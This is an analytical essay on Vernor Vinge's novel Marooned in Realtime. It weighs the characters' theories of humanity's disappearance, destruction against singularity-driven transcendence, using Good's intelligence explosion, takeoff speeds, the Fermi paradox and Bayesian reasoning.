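Both critics base their conclusion on the same speech, in which a character extends a two-thousand-year trend of accelerating progress through the twenty-third century. The character introduces the key step with "My guess is". Varga noted in 1987 that such a projection assumes people first avoid blowing themselves up and learn to control disease, population and pollution. Because the projection assumes that no disaster interrupted progress, it can't prove that none did.

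Vinge's characters refute one narrow theory, that bombs leveled every city. If they had, Rohan would have seen the marks in Delhi, and Chanson concedes the point at once. This doesn't refute the broader claim that a war on Earth killed everyone, but the people in space and the missing refugees make that claim very hard to defend. The theory that ecological collapse was the only cause is at least as hard to defend.

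The views of Raines and Mudge get less consideration. The narrator's joke about Raines's school of thought shows that Raines is bitter, but her bitterness has no bearing on whether people destroyed themselves. An engineered disease, or a war that spread through the whole solar system, remains possible at the end of the book. An act of God also remains possible, but only because no evidence could count against it.

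Chanson's theory is stronger than the critics suggest. Nobody at the party outargues him. Rohan raises a sensible objection and gets a sensible answer, and Wil leaves because he is bored. The best reason to doubt the theory is that Chanson has collected, reconstructed and interpreted much of the evidence himself, while already certain of what it meant.

Vinge's own expectations only partly support the critics. According to a reader's review of *Across Realtime* on BookWyrm, he writes in his afterword that he finds overwhelming evidence that a singularity is coming in the real world, but thinks it unlikely to end in such a clean disappearance. If he is right, the complete disappearance of humanity is as odd a result for a singularity as it is for a war.

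## The view that humanity became something greater

The speech that convinced Raulerson and Stephens fills about three pages of the novel, 109 to 111 in the edition Stephens cites. Neither critic names the speaker. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* attributes the theory to two astronauts among the survivors, Della Lu and Tunç Blumenthal. Blumenthal is the more likely speaker. The speaker knows what people could do in 2200 but can only guess about 2250, and Blumenthal seems to have left civilization closer to the disappearance than anyone else.

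### The argument step by step

The speaker reasons as follows:

1. During the last two thousand years of civilization, almost every measure of progress grew exponentially, which means that it kept doubling at regular intervals.
2. By 2200, people could raise human intelligence itself.
3. Intelligence is the basis of all progress.
4. By about 2250, people could therefore achieve any goal that a person can state objectively and without contradiction.
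5. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but we could not have understood them.

The speaker concludes that "Extinction" is the wrong word for what happened.

The claim about growth is partly history, because progress had continued until about 2200 and the speaker extrapolates only over the next fifty to a hundred years. The speaker also recalls that extending nineteenth-century trends gave predictions that looked absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound by the mid-twentieth century and men on the Moon a bit later, and that both came true. So a trend can continue well past the point where it looks believable, but some trends stop. Airline passengers could fly faster than sound from 1976 only until Concorde retired in 2003.

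In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), his essay for the NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge argues that greater intelligence speeds up progress. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection does. Humans can test responses in their heads and discard the bad ones, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge expects a similar jump when something can run those tests much faster than a human brain.

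Bobbles seem to contradict the boldest claim, that people could achieve any goal they could state. Opening a bobble early is such a goal, yet as far as any survivor knows, no force can do it. Either the people of 2250 couldn't do it, which would mean that intelligence had not removed every physical limit, or they could and chose to leave the travelers sealed in. However, the speaker introduces the claim as a guess, and the view that humanity became something greater requires only that people had enough power to go on changing themselves.

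Speed alone wouldn't make anyone's goals incomprehensible. A woman who thought a thousand times faster than her neighbors would finish her projects sooner, but her neighbors might understand every one of them. Vinge calls such a mind weakly superhuman, and uses "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different and greater kind. The last step of the speech requires strong superhumanity. Raising human intelligence by the year 2200 might lead to that, but the speaker gives no separate reason to think so.

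### From changed to gone

Even if every step is right, the argument establishes only that there were people whose goals we can't understand. Explaining why the Earth is empty takes at least two more premises. The first is that everyone outside a bobble changed, or that the changed people took or removed the rest. The second is that the changed people left, or stopped doing anything on Earth that a returning traveler would notice.

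Raulerson skips both premises in his *Introduction* when he writes that "logically, they could only have transcended". Stephens suggests that people may have turned their minds into software and beamed themselves toward another star, or left this dimension. These are reasonable guesses about how people might have left, but the speech contains neither.

Great changes don't normally make people disappear. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) makes the half-serious case that the Singularity has already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the close of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, which transformed how people lived, thought and organized themselves, but nobody vanished. Someone who believes humanity became something greater can correctly answer that the industrial revolution left human brains as they were, but they would still have to explain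 why people with better brains would go away.

Vinge's own essay gives this view little support. The best outcome he can imagine includes people "who remained unaltered", and he hopes that their successors will treat them kindly. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling expected even less unity. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2004) summarizes, he predicted several singularities on different schedules, in a messy process that would not end death. If Sterling were right about the novel's world, the Dasguptas should have found at least a few communities of latecomers and refusers in 2465.

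The theory is consistent with an empty Earth but gives little reason to expect one, whereas a plague that killed everybody would have emptied the planet by definition. A defender of the theory could say that people with almost unlimited power could live anywhere, so the Earth was no longer worth much to them. But people can have reason to keep a park or a birthplace they don't need. The speaker has also just said that we could not understand these people's goals, which makes it hard to explain with confidence why they left.

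### What the travelers' equipment shows

The survivors' machines are good evidence that progress was getting faster. The Korolevs' defenses are about a century ahead of the low-techs', but a century makes a large difference in any industrial age. A gap almost as large between people who left within months of each other would be much more remarkable.

A reader commenting on *Murder in deep time* remembers such a case, but warns that the details may be wrong after so many years. One couple expected an apocalypse and spent their life savings on the most advanced equipment they could buy before they went into stasis. A second couple left a few months later with supplies from the neighborhood store, as if they were going camping for the weekend. Technology had advanced so much in those months that the second couple had far better equipment, and the first couple hated them for it.

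A rough calculation shows how fast progress would have to be for this to happen. Suppose the savings were a thousand times what the campers spent, and the gap was six months. The campers could match the first couple only if the same money bought a thousand times as much by then. That takes about ten doublings, or one every eighteen days on average. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, ten doublings would take about twenty years.

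The story is evidence about what people could buy, which is not quite the same as how intelligent they were. What travelers own also depends on their money and taste. Monica Raines has little equipment because she wanted little, so estimating the high-techs' departure dates from their equipment would give the wrong date for her.

*Vinge's Road to the Singularity* gives an account closer to the speaker's. People slightly more intelligent than ordinary humans learned to distill antimatter from the Sun and worked out how to build a time machine. Two years later, another group, slightly more intelligent than the first, found both projects boring. If the account is accurate, people's interests were changing as quickly as their tools. But researchers also get bored with old projects for ordinary reasons, and two years of changing interests is weak evidence for why humanity disappeared.

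Henry Troup, another commenter on *Murder in deep time*, recalls that the traveler who left nearest the disappearance, apparently Blumenthal, hadn't really understood the Earth on his last visit. The traveler couldn't rule out that the supposed evidence of nuclear war had come from a really big survival game. His confusion supports the theory, because an intelligent man of the period was already losing track of what his contemporaries were doing. But if he couldn't tell a war from a game, his opinion about what people did next isn't worth much more than anyone else's.

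Marta Korolev's forecast of a singularity also deserves some credit, because a prediction usually counts for more than an explanation thought of afterward. However, the survivors can confirm only her prediction that travelers would come out of stasis and need help, which would have been just as true after a war.

### Why steady doubling is not enough

The speaker begins with exponential growth, which never reaches a point where anything breaks down. If human capability doubles every 20 years, it is 32 times as great after a century and about a thousand times as great after two, but each 20-year period still brings only one doubling.

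Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 10, the third 5, and so on. The total never exceeds 40 years, however many doublings there are.

| Doublings | Capability | Years needed if each takes 20 | Years needed if each takes half as long as the last | Time left before year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 years |
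| 2 | 4 | 40 | 30 | 10 years |
| 3 | 8 | 60 | 35 | 5 years |
| 5 | 32 | 100 | 38.75 | 15 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 | 2 weeks |
| 20 | about 1 million | 400 | 39.99996 | 20 minutes |

If C is capability and t is the number of years since the start, steady doubling gives C = 2^(t/20), which has a finite value at every date. The accelerating case gives C = 40/(40 − t), which has a mathematical singularity at t = 40, where the formula divides by zero and C has no value. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The comparison can be useful even if nothing in the world becomes infinite. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, defines a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, whether or not anything there becomes infinite.

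With steady doubling, the yearly gain is proportional to C, so a society with twice the capability makes twice as much progress each year, for example because it has twice as many researchers. In the accelerating case, the yearly gain is C²/40, so twice the capability brings four times the progress. That could happen if there were twice as many researchers and each were twice as good. Formulas of this kind give a limit at a definite date if the power of C is above 1, but not if it is 1 or less.

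The speech therefore depends much more on people having become able to raise their own intelligence than on the two thousand years of growth. Vinge similarly argues in his 1993 essay that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity, and that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about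 the timing, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

The record the survivors piece together looks like the accelerating column of the table. In Brand's (1999) retelling in *The Singularity*, innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days, and then the record stopped. Brand, a writer on technology and long-term thinking, reproduces a 1994 slide by Tom McKendree of Hughes Aircraft that shows the same pattern. Each new technology on the slide is more powerful than the last and is replaced sooner, so the overall curve is "hyperexponential". In the table, the time left always equals the length of the last doubling. If the same rule held in the novel, people who saw a doubling take three days would have had three days left.

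### Four ways to become more intelligent

Good was writing about machines, but the speaker talks about raising human intelligence. In his 1993 essay, Vinge lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Researchers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, perhaps together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman being.
- Connections between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
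- Biologists improve the human brain directly.

Vinge uses the term "intelligence amplification" for better networks and closer connections, and in 2005 he adds biological improvement. In the novel, the route to greater intelligence is mainly amplification, and the high-techs' headbands are an early stage of it.

Vinge thinks amplifying human intelligence is probably much easier than building an artificial mind, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. An engineer building a mind from nothing would first have to find out what a mind is. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He was less confident about wiring computers into brains. He wrote that a link of even 100 bits per second would greatly help a stroke patient, but that a fast link through the optic nerve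 would need an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. He suggested that the connections might have to be in place while the brain was forming in the embryo.

If a method works only on embryos, each improved generation has to grow up before it can design the next, so a round takes about twenty years however intelligent the designers are. Growth could still be rapid, but the rounds would not get shorter. The accelerating column in the doubling example requires improvements that adults can make to themselves repeatedly, within weeks or days. A headband that connects to better and better machines could work that way.

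Amplification also explains an empty Earth better than Good's machines do. If only machines had become superhuman, a theory would have to account for both the machines and the people. The machines might have killed the people, and Vinge lists human extinction as a possible result, but that would be Chanson's theory with machines in place of aliens. If people themselves became superhuman, the missing people would have had the power to leave.

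It is harder to see how amplification reached everyone. Some people normally get expensive equipment years before others, and a reviewer of Vinge's essay warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". A network that woke up together with its users would better explain why nobody was left, because it would change everyone connected to it at once. Vinge discusses this possibility too, and notes that some would consider it a nightmare. But it would still leave out anyone who had disconnected, and some people have always refused new technology.

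Vinge's friend Mike Gannis argued that millions of years of evolution have left humans with violent instincts, while a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted this as a real danger of amplification. In the world of the novel, people could therefore have become greater than human and then killed one another. Neither the technology gap nor the antimatter project is evidence against that outcome, since both date from before the disappearance.

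### How abrupt the change was

In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguishes between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree afterward about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and gives no obvious warning. He is hopeful about a soft takeoff but says a hard one would be more like a natural disaster than a social change.

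In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines how a hard takeoff might begin. His laboratory builds a human-level artificial intelligence around noon on a Friday, and everyone goes out to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He estimates that electronics works a million to a hundred million times faster than the brain. At a million times human speed, the program would do nearly eight thousand years' worth of thinking by nine on Monday morning. Amplified humans would have been slower than this as long as any essential step of their thinking still took place in living brain tissue.

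The survivors provide a rough test of the two speeds. Excluding the New Mexicans and the Peacers, who traveled in groups, there are fewer than a hundred. Suppose eighty left independently and at an even rate over the 150 years before the disappearance, or about one every two years. About five should then have left during a takeoff that lasted ten years, and almost certainly none during one that lasted 100 hours.

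None of the survivors saw the end, which favors a very fast change. But Vinge's hard takeoff comes without obvious signs, and here there were many. Marta saw a singularity coming, the campers' equipment had overtaken the first couple's in months, and the Earth puzzled Blumenthal while people still lived on it. The accelerating column reconciles these facts, because the change would look soft to anyone who left early, even if it looked hard to those who stayed. Half of the forty years pass during the first doubling, when life changes no faster than it did before, and everything after the tenth doubling happens in the last two weeks.

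One weakness of the test is that people may not have kept leaving at the same rate. Travelers skip ahead hoping for a more interesting future, and the present may have become interesting enough. People who had stopped aging and could achieve nearly any goal had little reason to enter a bobble. In that case, the takeoff could have lasted decades without any of the travelers having witnessed it.

Accelerating progress would also help explain a small inconsistency in the speaker's dates. If people could achieve any goal by 2250 and became incomprehensible fifty years later, they should still have been understandable in the 2260s, when by Rohan's rough estimate they had already disappeared. Someone who expected steady progress would allow fifty years for that change. If each step took less time than the last, the same change could take a few years or less.

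### Whether growth would have leveled off

A single technology's growth usually slows as it approaches some limit, so its curve looks like a stretched S. The early part of that curve is almost impossible to tell from exponential growth. In the standard formula, a technology at 1 percent of its ceiling still grows at 99 percent of its original rate, although seven more doublings at that rate would carry it past the ceiling. A traveler who left soon after 2200 and remembered only rapid progress could not have known how much more was to come.

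One reply is that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. Vinge pictures hardware progress as a curve that lies on top of the curves of many individual technologies. Stephens points out that Moore's law has to end because engineers cannot make circuits smaller than atoms allow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts this, but he goes much further than Vinge and treats the transistor as only the latest stage of a trend that runs through all computing and even biological evolution. Stephens objects that Kurzweil chooses which past events to count as milestones, and that he has a lot of freedom in choosing them because the record of the distant past is thin. The same complaint applies to the speaker in the novel, who says that almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years but doesn't name the measures.

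A better reply is that growth could have leveled off and still produced a singularity. The speaker's argument requires only enough intelligence that ordinary people could no longer follow events. If the ceiling was a thousand times the human level, growth would have leveled off long after Wil Brierson or Yelén Korolev had stopped understanding what was happening. The objection succeeds only if the ceiling was close to the human level. There is no obvious reason why it should be, since the human brain evolved within the limits of skull size and food supply, rather than to maximize intelligence.

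### Whether intelligence was the bottleneck

More intelligence speeds up progress only if a lack of intelligence was holding it back. The speaker calls intelligence "the basis of all progress", but an inventor also needs materials, energy and time to run experiments. A brilliant engineer may design a solar antimatter plant in an afternoon and still wait years for somebody to build it. If each round of improvement includes a fixed delay like this, no doubling can take less time than the delay.

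Vinge takes seriously a version of this problem in which software is the bottleneck. In his 2005 talk he suggests, as a kind of Murphy's law, that the maximum effectiveness of a software system might grow only as the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so hardware about a thousand times more powerful would bring only ten such gains. Large software projects would fail, and engineers would lack the programs they needed to design radically better hardware.

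His 1993 essay describes a similar failure. Hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the complicated work of designing it, and no superhuman intelligence emerges. Vinge writes that people would probably consider this a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent predicted a very similar future in 1969, though he allowed that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast. *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) considers a leveling-off scenario alongside the Singularity, in which programmers choose between digging through ancient code and rewriting programs that already exist. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

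In a related objection to Good's explosion, the philosopher Max More doubted that human-level minds would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent ones. *Singularity Analysis* replies that an artificial intelligence would probably get stuck on understanding its own architecture, but that once it understood this, it could redesign itself and would "go all the way". The human equivalent would be fully understanding the brain. People who could already raise their own intelligence by 2200 must have understood a good deal about the brain, but a drug or a headband can make people cleverer without anyone knowing why the brain works as it does.

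The best evidence against a bottleneck is again the story of the two couples. The campers had bought their machines at a neighborhood store. If the story is right, manufacturing was keeping up with invention at that point, though a bottleneck could still have appeared later. But a bottleneck alone would not have killed anyone or given anyone a reason to leave. The travelers would have come home to a rich, stagnant world with billions of people in it.

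## What the evidence on Earth and among the stars can settle

The survivors have good records of the world before the disappearance and good pictures of the Earth after it, with a gap of about eight centuries between them. Wil looks up the suspects and his own family in the 2201 edition of GreenInc, a commercial database. Della Lu has an edition one year newer, but her travels damaged it, and much of its material on the late twenty-second century is missing or out of order. Don Robinson's satellite film begins after the gap, early in the fourth millennium.

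### What the ruins and the silence are worth

Evidence helps decide between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. Most of the survivors' evidence does not meet this condition.

| Evidence | If humanity was destroyed | If humanity transcended |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi empty and falling down in 2465 | Likely after a disease, unlikely after bombing | Likely, if nobody stayed to look after it |
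| Craters at Los Angeles and Beijing | Likely after a war or an attack | Possible, but it needs a separate cause |
| The Norcross graffiti and the Charon tape | Likely, if Chanson reads them correctly | Unlikely on his reading, unremarkable on others |
| Databases useless within decades | Nearly certain | Nearly certain, unless somebody kept them running |
| Almost no traces after fifty million years | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
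| No eyewitness | Certain | Certain |
| No word from anyone since | Nearly certain | Uncertain |

The craters would be the best evidence for a violent end if anyone could date them closely. A photograph from the third millennium proves only that the explosion came before the photograph. The people of Los Angeles might already have been gone for fifty years when two returning travelers fought over the ruins. Such fights did happen. Yelén says the well-armed looters known as grave robbers lasted until thirty million years ago, and Marta's diary recalls a battle with them that she feared would destroy everything. Radioactive residue can't distinguish a later fight from an attack that killed the city's people, because a one percent error in a date of fifty million years is half a million years.

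Nobody can question the man who found the Charon tape. He is apparently the Bill Sánchez whom Yelén mentions among the easygoing travelers who gave up early. The tape should have kept well, since Charon has no weather, but the survivors rely mainly on Chanson's interpretation of it. Chanson also reconstructed the graffiti, and if he misread one message, he may have misread the other for the same reason. The two therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of an invasion.

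Silence counts somewhat against transcendence, because people with enormous powers, unlike the dead, could have made contact at any time in fifty million years, and it would have taken only one of them. How strongly it counts depends on how likely they were to try. Perhaps they watch and prefer not to interfere, an idea that astronomers call the zoo hypothesis when they apply it to aliens. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, reports that Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch see many problems with the hypothesis but still consider it stronger than any other explanation for why we have found no sign of aliens. If the vanished humans behaved this way, silence would be as likely after transcendence as after a massacre, so it wouldn't be evidence for either.

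### Why there is no witness

The survivors would be the same people, and would have seen just as little, whether a plague killed everyone in realtime or everyone in realtime transcended. This is a selection effect, because whatever spared the survivors also kept them from observing the disappearance. They can't treat the lack of an eyewitness as a clue to what happened, since any complete disappearance would have left no eyewitnesses.

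Della comes closest to being an exception. She left for another star in 2202, so if humanity disappeared around 2260, she was at most about 58 light-years away. She may have spent part of the voyage out of stasis, and light from humanity's last years on Earth would have caught up with her ship. But she apparently recorded nothing decisive, since the survivors are still arguing.

A selection effect also shaped the opinions that Wil hears. Monica Raines left seven years before Della, and says she went because she saw the end coming. People who were hopeful about the 2200s had less reason to leave, so the travelers probably include too many pessimists. Later losses narrowed the group further. Yelén counts about fifty high-techs at one time or another, and most of the sensible ones settled down and died in the first few million years. Della tells Wil that he is left with the worst of the worst.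 The few people whose theories he collects were stubborn enough to keep traveling for fifty million years, which helps explain why they hold those theories so firmly.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how far a piece of evidence should change somebody's mind. Let D stand for "humanity was destroyed", T for "humanity transcended" and E for the evidence. If D and T are the only possibilities, then

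odds of D against T after E = odds before E × (probability of E if D ÷ probability of E if T).

The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from the novel. Suppose Chanson starts 90 percent sure that humanity was destroyed, Blumenthal gives it a 10 percent chance, and an undecided person gives it 50 percent.

They first consider the lack of an eyewitness. It has a probability of 1 under both theories, so the fraction is 1 and nobody changes their view. Surprising evidence can be just as useless. If the Charon tape had only a 2 percent chance of existing under either theory, the fraction would be 0.02 ÷ 0.02, which is also 1.

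They then consider the fifty million years of silence. If the silence is certain given that humanity was destroyed, and has a probability of one half given that humanity transcended, the fraction is 2, and the undecided person goes from even odds to 2 to 1 for destruction. Finally, they consider the rapid acceleration of technology shortly before humanity disappeared. Transcendence would need this acceleration, while a disaster could have come at any time. If the acceleration is therefore assumed to be four times as likely under transcendence, the fraction is one quarter.

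| Belief that humanity was destroyed | At the start | After the missing eyewitness | After the silence | After the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanson | 90% | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| Undecided person | 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Blumenthal | 10% | 10% | 18% | 5% |

All three reason correctly from the same facts but end almost as far apart as they began. They would also have to agree on the fractions, which is unlikely. Raines could object that better technology also means better weapons, so she would expect acceleration before a disaster. If she is right, the last fraction is close to 1, so the last column is almost the same as the one before it.

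### What Della Lu found

Della and her husband, Miguel Rosas, became famous in the 2150s for exploring the outer Solar System, and he died on an expedition to a body called the Dark Companion. She went to Gatewood's Star because she was grieving and wanted to be alone, not to investigate the disappearance. That mission took twelve hundred years, and she returned around 3400 to an Earth with nobody on it. Her longest voyages came after that, reaching as far as the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 light-years away, and they took up most of the nine thousand years she has lived.

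Della's database holds pictures of a world where plants float in the sky, and of stars crowded around something dark. Wil sees what look like ruins on a planet under a huge reddish sun. He finds no other sign of intelligence in the files, but he can't search them properly because they respond only to Della's headband. His queries bring back something like hallucinations, or fragments of a simulated personality that he recognizes as Rosas.

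Della tells him that intelligence is extremely rare. She says that things like the fire-setting birds on the Californian island, however freakish they may look, are a thousand times more common than the evolution of intelligence. She thinks the Sun will probably become a red giant before the Earth produces another intelligent species. In all her travels she found only two other civilizations, both long gone. Each seemed to have vanished much as humanity did, and neither left proof of the cause.

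Her figure of a thousand is hard to reconcile with her own sightings. She has met fire-setting animals once before, in the Magellanic Cloud, which makes two known cases, compared with three known civilizations. She may be counting other strange adaptations along with fire-setting. Ruins may also stay visible much longer than an animal's habits do, in which case her sightings would overrepresent civilizations.

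Wil also can't work out how common dead civilizations are from the two ruins she found, because he doesn't know how she chose which stars to visit. If she spent one year of her life at each star, she visited about 9,000 of the hundred billion or more in the Galaxy, or roughly one in eleven million. If she had chosen those stars at random, two ruins would imply more than twenty million dead civilizations in the Galaxy, too many to call rare. But she presumably went to the most promising stars and used telescopes and probes to rule out many others.

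Her finding only ruins is less ominous than it sounds. Suppose a civilization lasts ten thousand years and leaves ruins that remain recognizable for fifty million. A traveler who arrived at a random moment in that period would find the civilization still alive about once in 5,000 visits. Brin (2012), in *solutions to fermi paradox contest*, told a reader that technological species might never overlap in time, but that this explanation works only if there are very few of them. Travel also changes the odds. Brin, a science fiction writer trained in astrophysics, pointed out that if visitors had flushed even one toilet on the early Earth, the effect on life would still show in the rocks.

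### One cause or several

Three similar disappearances suggest a common cause, and Chanson could immediately propose an attacker that hunted down civilizations. This explanation relies less on coincidence than the others, because one determined hunter could finish off species that would never all have destroyed themselves. But the hunter would have to be a civilization that had lasted for millions of years, and Della never met it. Nobody pursued her as she crossed the Galaxy alone, setting off nuclear bombs behind her ship.

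Self-destruction would explain the disappearance without involving a hidden party. Any species that learns enough physics and biology can probably kill itself, so the danger should arise on every inhabited world. Why the results should look alike is less clear, since one species might die in a nuclear war and another from an engineered disease. Transcendence explains the similarity better, because any species that left by choice would leave the same empty houses behind.

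This would be good evidence if the ruins were fresh. But Della arrived millions of years later, after weather and geology had removed most of what distinguishes a bombed city from an abandoned one. A stranger who landed on the novel's Earth and dug up a few fossil foundations but found no people would count humanity as another case of the same kind, whatever had happened in the twenty-third century. The similarity that impressed Della may be due mostly to the age of the sites.

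She is not neutral either. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* counts her among those who believe humanity transcended, and she is the only person who has seen the alien ruins. Chanson has the same advantage with much of the evidence on Earth.

### Where everybody is

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos why there was no sign of anyone else in the universe, a puzzle now called the Fermi paradox. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a technological species would need 1 to 100 million years to spread through the Galaxy. The Galaxy's disk is about ten billion years old, so somebody could have settled all of it several times over. The survivors in the novel have tested this by accident, because they have waited fifty million years, well within that range, and nobody has settled the empty Earth.

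In the 2003 interview with Blaschke, Vinge compared Fermi's question about space to wondering about a singularity in our future, and said the two were "almost to me the dual of each other." He was using the term more loosely than mathematicians do, for whom a result about one problem can be translated into a result about its dual. Both of Vinge's questions concern minds greater than ours: we can't see past their arrival in our future, and we don't see the ones that ought to exist already in space. He added that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilization that had not yet gone through a singularity. If he is right, we would have the most trouble understanding the aliens most able to reach us.

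If every civilization reached a singularity and then left, the sky would be silent, but a silent sky doesn't show that this happened because there are simpler explanations for it.

The economist Robin Hanson described the general problem in the 1990s. Many steps lie between dead matter and a species that visibly fills the Galaxy, and since no species has filled it, at least one step must be very hard. He called this obstacle the Great Filter and asked whether it is behind us or still ahead. By his reasoning, finding life on other planets would be bad news, because it would mean that the early steps are easy and the hard one may still be ahead. Della found plenty of life and hardly any intelligence, so most of the filter in the novel lies between life and intelligence. Three civilizations got past it and none of them spread across the stars, which suggests a second obstacle later on. The survivors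 can't use Hanson's argument to determine whether that obstacle is death or departure, since it is based only on which civilizations are visible.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, concluded that the lack of any sign of aliens may need no explanation. Earlier writers had multiplied their best guesses for quantities such as the number of stars and the chance of life, and estimated that the Galaxy holds many civilizations. The three argued that single best guesses hide the uncertainty in some of these quantities, which spans many powers of ten. Suppose, for example, that a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, and that the chance of a civilization at each star is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a million billion. The average number of civilizations is about 50, but there is a 50% chance that the smaller figure is the true one, in which case the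 galaxy is almost certainly empty. Using realistic uncertainties, they found it not at all unlikely that humanity is alone in the Galaxy, or even in the observable universe.

Their result removes much of the support that the silent sky seems to give to transcendence. They complain that people adopt theories of universal self-destruction or concealment because these would answer Fermi's question, without independent reasons to believe them. They also conclude that the paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about humanity's survival. The novel provides other grounds, since Della has seen two sets of ruins and humanity is gone. But in the real world, we still don't know how rare intelligence is. In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that human intelligence may not have depended on a series of very improbable steps.

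Monica Raines has an answer to Fermi too, although she offers it only as an explanation of what happened on Earth. She tells Wil that by the late twenty-second century, meeting one person's needs required open pits dozens of kilometers long, and that moving industry to the asteroids would have delayed the collapse by only a few decades. She could be right about the delay, since if consumption doubles every three years, a supply a thousand times larger lasts only about thirty years longer. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* applies a similar idea to the Galaxy, suggesting that nobody has filled it because no intelligent species can sustain exponential growth. That would explain the absence of colonists but not the absence of people on their home planet, because a species can also stop growing and live within its means.

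The astrophysicist Robin Corbet made a related suggestion in 2025, which he called "radical mundanity". He proposed that a modest number of civilizations share the Galaxy, and that none has gone very far beyond our technology or wants to. If he is right, most real civilizations meet neither of the fates that Vinge's characters argue about.

### Whether everyone would have to leave

John Smart, a writer on the future of technology, developed the idea of universal transcendence in a 2012 paper on what he calls the transcension hypothesis. He observes that human technology keeps doing more with less space, time, energy and matter. He infers that an advanced civilization would turn inward, building ever smaller and denser machinery, until it reached conditions like those near a black hole. Smart believes this happens to every civilization that advances far enough, much as embryos of a species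 develop toward the same adult form.

A forum comment, *Alternate explanations for rarity of intelligence*, suggests a more modest version, in which a civilization reaches an AI singularity, perhaps moves its minds into computers and loses interest in the stars. The survivors could look for evidence of either version, because even a civilization that turned inward would have a physical location. Minds in computers need hardware and power, and a black hole has gravity. The Korolevs have kept machines around the Solar System for fifty million years without finding such a place, though Wil never asks Della about the dark thing in her picture.

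The main objection to theories of this kind is that they allow no exceptions. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord raise it against mass self-destruction, noting that if only 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, the paradox would be hardly any smaller. The objection applies equally to departure, since one civilization that stayed and spread would be enough to fill the sky. If each of N civilizations has a probability p of disappearing, independently of the others, the probability that they all disappear is p^N. With a thousand civilizations and p at 99 percent, that is about 1 in 23,000.

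Della's finding makes this objection much weaker in the novel. With only three civilizations, each could have had a 20 percent chance of staying, and all three would still disappear about half the time. Not every civilization has to transcend if very few reach the point where they could. But this rarity also makes the theory less necessary, because a Galaxy with so few inhabitants would look empty anyway.

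The same objection applies on a smaller scale within each civilization. Suppose a billion people lived in the 2250s and one in a million refused to go. A thousand would have stayed, more than three times as many as the colony has now, with two centuries to multiply before the Dasguptas came out. Chanson and Raines can't rely heavily on this objection, however, because a disease that spared one person in a million would also have left a thousand people. Every theory of the disappearance has to explain why there were no exceptions, and an attacker who searched for them explains it best.

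Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argues that the first species to spread through a galaxy destroys the others without noticing, as a construction crew destroys an anthill. He considers this simpler than answers that rest on Great Filters and several other disputed assumptions. But if such a species had cleared the Earth to make room for itself, it should have used the room, and after fifty million years the planet is occupied by spiders and fishing monkeys instead.

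### What would settle it

The survivors' best hope of learning what happened is a bobble that hasn't burst yet. The Peacers' mistake shows that a planned jump of fifty years can turn into one of fifty million, and Chanson considers a comet's orbit a slightly safer place for a bobble than the old rock of Canada. Somebody who left in the last week of civilization might still be inside one. If she came out and described an epidemic, or ships that nobody recognized, her account would nearly settle the argument.

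Her testimony would be much weaker evidence for transcendence. Suppose she said that she had left because her neighbors had become impossible to understand and frightened her. Blumenthal would welcome this as support, but Raines could answer that such people were the kind who might blow up the world a day later. Because she left before the end, she could describe a disaster already under way but could not have seen a transcendence completed. To confirm one, the survivors would probably need to hear from the people who transcended.

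Objects could help as well. A stasis field full of plague victims would preserve the germ along with the bodies. More writing from Charon, or from any other world without weather, would let others test Chanson's reading of the tape. If Della met his aliens and found human belongings among them, even Rohan Dasgupta would have to concede.

Watching another civilization reach the same point would be better still. The observer would have to stay in realtime, since a bobble would hide the event from her as it hid the last one. Raines hopes to be present if the spiders become intelligent, but she lives only about one year in every million. If she spends that year in week-long visits, she comes out about every 19,000 years, so a species that went from its first farms to its disappearance in ten thousand years would have a roughly even chance of doing so between visits.

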